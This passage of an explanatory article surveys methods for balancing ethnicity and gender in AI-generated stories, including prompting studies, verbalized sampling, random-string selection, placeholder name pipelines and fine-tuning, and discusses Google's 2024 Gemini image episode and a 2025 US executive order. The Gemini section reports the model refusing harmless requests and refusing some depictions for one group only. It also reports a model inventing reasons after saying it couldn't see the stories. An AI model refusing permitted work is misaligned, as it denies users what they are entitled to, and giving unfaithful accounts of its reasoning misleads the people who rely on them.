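Stating the target as a percentage in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the average error rose in all four models they tested. Each request is separate, so a model writing one of 100 stories about a nurse has no access to the other 99. If the prompt specifies 90% women, making the nurse a woman is the best guess for every story, so all 100 nurses end up as women.

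### Showing models an account of their own bias

A model can keep count if it writes all the stories in one reply. Dimgba and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for 24 stories at a time about meeting people who work in a given field. They used 25 broad occupational groups, such as healthcare and construction, and three prompts:

1. The plain prompt asked only that each character have an ethnicity and a gender.
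2. The balanced prompt asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders".
3. For the final prompt, the researchers first told the model how its characters from the plain prompt were distributed and asked it to explain why. They then requested 24 new stories, asked for balance again and told the model to take its own explanation into account.

One batch per combination produced 5,400 stories. The target was 25% each for people of European, African, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent.

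With the plain prompt, all three models over-represented Asian and Pacific Islander characters, especially in science, healthcare and management, and under-represented African and Hispanic ones. European characters usually came second. GPT-4 Turbo's distance from the target fell from 23.5% with the plain prompt to 20.3% with the final one, so about five characters in a batch of 24 would still have had to change group to match it.

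The effect was clearer for combinations of ethnicity and gender. There are eight of these, so each should have 12.5% of the characters. The table shows the average shares of the most and least common combinations, calculated from the published ratios.

| Model | Balanced prompt | Final prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5% and 6.3% | 16.3% and 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.5% and 7.5% | 16.3% and 10.6% |
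| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.0% and 8.1% | 22.5% and 7.9% |

Claude and Llama came noticeably closer to the target, but GPT-4 Turbo's least common combination did not become more common. For gender alone, the extra step helped only Claude. The next table gives the percentage of occupations with exactly 12 men and 12 women.

| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Final prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
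| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Dimgba and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explanations, but the final prompt also adds a request to the balanced one, for a balance of genders "within each ethnicity", which is exactly what the test of combinations measures. That phrase alone could explain the better scores. A fourth prompt with the new wording and no explanation would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the explanations.

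The explanations also may not reveal why a model wrote what it did. Llama's explanation for including few White managers was that it might have been correcting a historical imbalance. One reply from GPT-4 Turbo stated that the model couldn't see the stories, then gave reasons anyway. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as texts that point to recurring associations, which is more defensible than treating them as a model's insight into itself.

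The final prompt produced a more even mix of people, but some sample stories still stereotyped them. Llama's stories about food workers gave each character a national dish: Carlos, a Mexican-American baker, makes empanadas, Rohan runs an Indian food truck known for its chicken tikka masala, and Nneoma, a Nigerian caterer, is famous for her jollof rice. Other descriptions improved. In Claude's stories, common words about Asian characters changed from ones like "patient" and "explained" to ones like "optimized" and "led".

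### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose another change to the prompt, verbalized sampling, as a remedy for mode collapse. The user asks for, say, five stories with a probability for each, and a program can then pick one at random. When they asked a model directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three of their examples continued with a woman called Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, the examples were about an email from a friend named Mark, the death of the last star, and a DJ named Frankie who collapses at his turntables.

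In creative writing, the method produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. On a poetry task, a post-trained model kept about 67% of its base version's diversity with the method, compared with 24% with direct requests. Human raters also found the stories modestly more varied (3.06 compared with 2.74 on a four-point scale).

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that a plain request for a list of all possible answers did about as well or better. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with verbalized sampling.

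The larger problem for ethnic representation is that Zhang and colleagues want to recover the distribution the model learned from its training text, by undoing the sharpening that post-training causes. If main characters in that text are 60% John, 30% Maria and 10% Ahmed, perfect success would reproduce those shares, which might match the population, the setting or neither. Verbalized sampling also doesn't stop Maria from being the struggling student in every story that includes her.

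### Leaving the choice to chance

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, bring a model's choices closer to chosen probabilities by prompting it to write a random string and then use that string to pick among the options. One strategy the models used was to add up the characters' numeric codes and take the remainder after a division.

Suppose the model has to match the ethnic mix of the country's nurses and writes the string "k7Q". The character codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, and dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 43. If the numbers 0 to 49 stand for group A, 50 to 59 for B, 60 to 94 for C and 95 to 99 for D, this nurse belongs to group A. A longer string works better because small biases in the individual characters tend to cancel out.

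For GPT-4o, the method reduced the distance from the target by 72% to 92% in five tests. It also helped the other four models in every test, except that QwQ-32B did worse on a fair choice between two options. The options in these tests had nothing to do with ethnicity, and a model might behave differently when asked to pick a character's race at random. But the method at least separates the choice of group from the associations that a word like "nurse" brings up.

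Ordinary software can draw random numbers more reliably, so a company that produces many stories can take the choice away from the model entirely:

1. Set a target for each role, such as the experienced nurse and the trainee.
2. Have the model write the story with a placeholder for each character.
3. Have a program draw a group for each placeholder according to the target.
4. Draw a name from a list for that group, preferably one that readers have checked.
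5. Replace the placeholders with the names and check the story for contradictions.

Because the names are added after it writes the text, the model can't make Maria worse at English or give Ahmed a war-torn past. If the two roles have the same targets, every group's subordination ratio will be close to 1 in a large sample.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested the placeholder step, but let the model suggest the names. It offers five sets of names with probabilities, and a program favours sets with names it has rarely used. The weight of each set is:

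weight = p × exp(−λ × s)

Here p is the probability the model gave the set, s is the sum of how often its names have already appeared, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is naming one character and gives Elara a probability of 60% and Ngozi 10%. So far, 20% of the characters are named Elara and none are named Ngozi. If λ is 20, the weights are 0.6 × e^(−4) ≈ 0.011 for Elara and 0.1 for Ngozi, so the program picks Ngozi about nine times as often as Elara.

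Across 20 models, writing the story first, asking for several sets of names, and applying the penalty reduced the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The first two steps alone cut repetition by 89%. Banning a list of overused names worked much worse. The models overused other names instead, and the share of names that exist in official registers fell by more than half.

Less repetition doesn't guarantee more ethnic variety. A program could satisfy the formula by replacing a thousand Sarahs with a thousand different names, all of them typical of White Americans. This is why step 3 draws the group before the name.

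The main drawback of placeholders is that ethnicity is just a label added at the end. That works for a story about a late train, but in a story about a wedding in Rajasthan, the name, the food and the ceremony have to fit together. A program that inserts "Fatima" into a Hindu wedding makes a mistake. For such stories, the model must be given the group before it writes, which could bring stereotypes back.

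### Training towards a target

A developer can also train the model itself. Jiang and colleagues tuned four small Qwen and Llama models to match chosen gender and race shares for 39 occupations in the UK and the US. For gender, the target was either the real workforce's shares or an even split. For race, they used only an even split among five US groups.

They add a special token to the model's vocabulary for each group, which the model produces before the rest of its answer. Training then has two goals. One brings the probabilities of these tokens close to the target, and the other makes the text that follows fit the token. The quantity to minimise is:

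loss = KL(target ‖ token probabilities) + preference loss

Preference training also uses KL as a measure of distance. The preference loss rewards answers that match their token and penalises those that don't.

The table gives the average error for Qwen2.5-7B across six short-answer tests. The error is the average difference between each group's actual and target shares.

| Method | Average error |
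| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.267 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 |
| Training on examples in the target proportions | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.333 |
| Special tokens | 0.085 |

Even simple training on suitably mixed examples cut the error in half. Preference optimisation made it worse because it teaches a model which of two answers is better, when the aim is to give both in the right proportions. With an even split as the target, it left all four models with a gender error of 0.500, the maximum, which means that each model always chose the same gender for a given occupation.

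If a model always chooses the same one of five races, its error against an even split is (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.32. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.319, so it must have given nearly everyone in an occupation the same race. Training with special tokens reduced the error to 0.111, but about 28% of the answers would still have to change to reach an even split (5 × 0.111 / 2 ≈ 0.28).

These successes did not carry over to stories about "a day in the life" of someone in each occupation, where no method reliably controlled the character's gender. With an even gender split in the US as the target, training Qwen2.5-7B with special tokens left the error at 0.38. The same method did make the stories' emotional tone more balanced, so the tokens could influence a story, but apparently not enough to overcome the link between a job and a gender.

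Jiang and colleagues left race out of the story test because they considered it inappropriate to include race in storytelling. But a character's name often suggests an ethnic group even when nobody asked for one. The best training method for setting racial shares therefore remains untested on stories, where names matter most.

Training on more data from the target population may help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four small models on people's survey answers. Before this training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the models. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

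The ratio measures only variety, so a model could reach the right level with the wrong majority. For example, if groups have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, two random characters have a 46% chance of belonging to the same group (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), whichever group has the 60%. Developers would also need a large set of stories whose characters already match the target, and someone would have to write or select them.

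### Google's images of 2024

A correction can go wrong when it applies a target to a request that already determines who should appear. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's chatbot Gemini became able to generate images of people, users began posting its historical pictures. When asked for German soldiers in 1943, Gemini produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and it produced similar pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of White people while fulfilling the same requests for other groups.

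Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun refusing harmless requests. Google started to restore the feature for some paying users in late August.

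Raghavan still defended the original aim. He wrote that someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want to see a range of people, whereas someone who asks for a White veterinarian or a Black teacher should get exactly that. The same distinction applies to stories. If a prompt asks for a story about "a nurse in Leeds", the nurse's ethnicity is open and any of the four targets could apply. There is little choice of ethnicity for "a German soldier in 1943" and none for "my grandmother Fatima".

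The nurse stories could also be overcorrected, even though there is no historical fact to check them against. If developers trained a model to avoid majority names and the share of nurses from group A fell to 10%, the result would miss all four targets, but nobody reading a single story would notice. This may have happened with the American worker profiles that under-represented White people by about 20 points or more, although the researchers could not establish the cause.

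Critics, many of them conservatives, saw the images as proof that Google had put its politics ahead of the truth and was willing to erase White people from their own history. Defenders of the general effort replied that earlier image generators had drawn mostly White people for well-paid jobs, and that this problem was real even if the remedy was badly designed. Both points are compatible with Google's explanation.

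### The US order on "woke AI"

The images became part of the justification for an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures and lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an objectionable practice.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer questions of fact or analysis accurately, including questions about history. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier whose contract is ended for breaking these terms may have to pay for shutting the system down.

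The order covers only what the government buys. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on how to apply it and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A company that sells the same model to the government and the public may still prefer to change it for all its customers.

Supporters argue that people should get what they ask for, and that a company shouldn't secretly change the race of the people in an answer to promote its own view of society. Government staff also need to be able to rely on a model's account of history. The Gemini case strongly supports this position because the corrections were hidden, users hadn't requested them, and the results were false.

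Opponents object to the government deciding which views count as ideological. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy a threat to civil liberties and warned that it would discourage companies from reducing bias in their models. Leaving the output alone isn't neutral either. Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly everyone in each occupation the same race, a pattern that came from its developer's choices about data and training and doesn't match any real workforce.

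It is unclear how the order would treat the nurse stories. Users who request them aren't asking for facts, so the first principle hardly applies. Adjusting the cast to equal shares could count as manipulating representation. On a strict reading, so could adjusting it to match real nurses. The order makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see, which suggests that a developer could publish the target it uses for open-ended requests and let users ask for a different cast.
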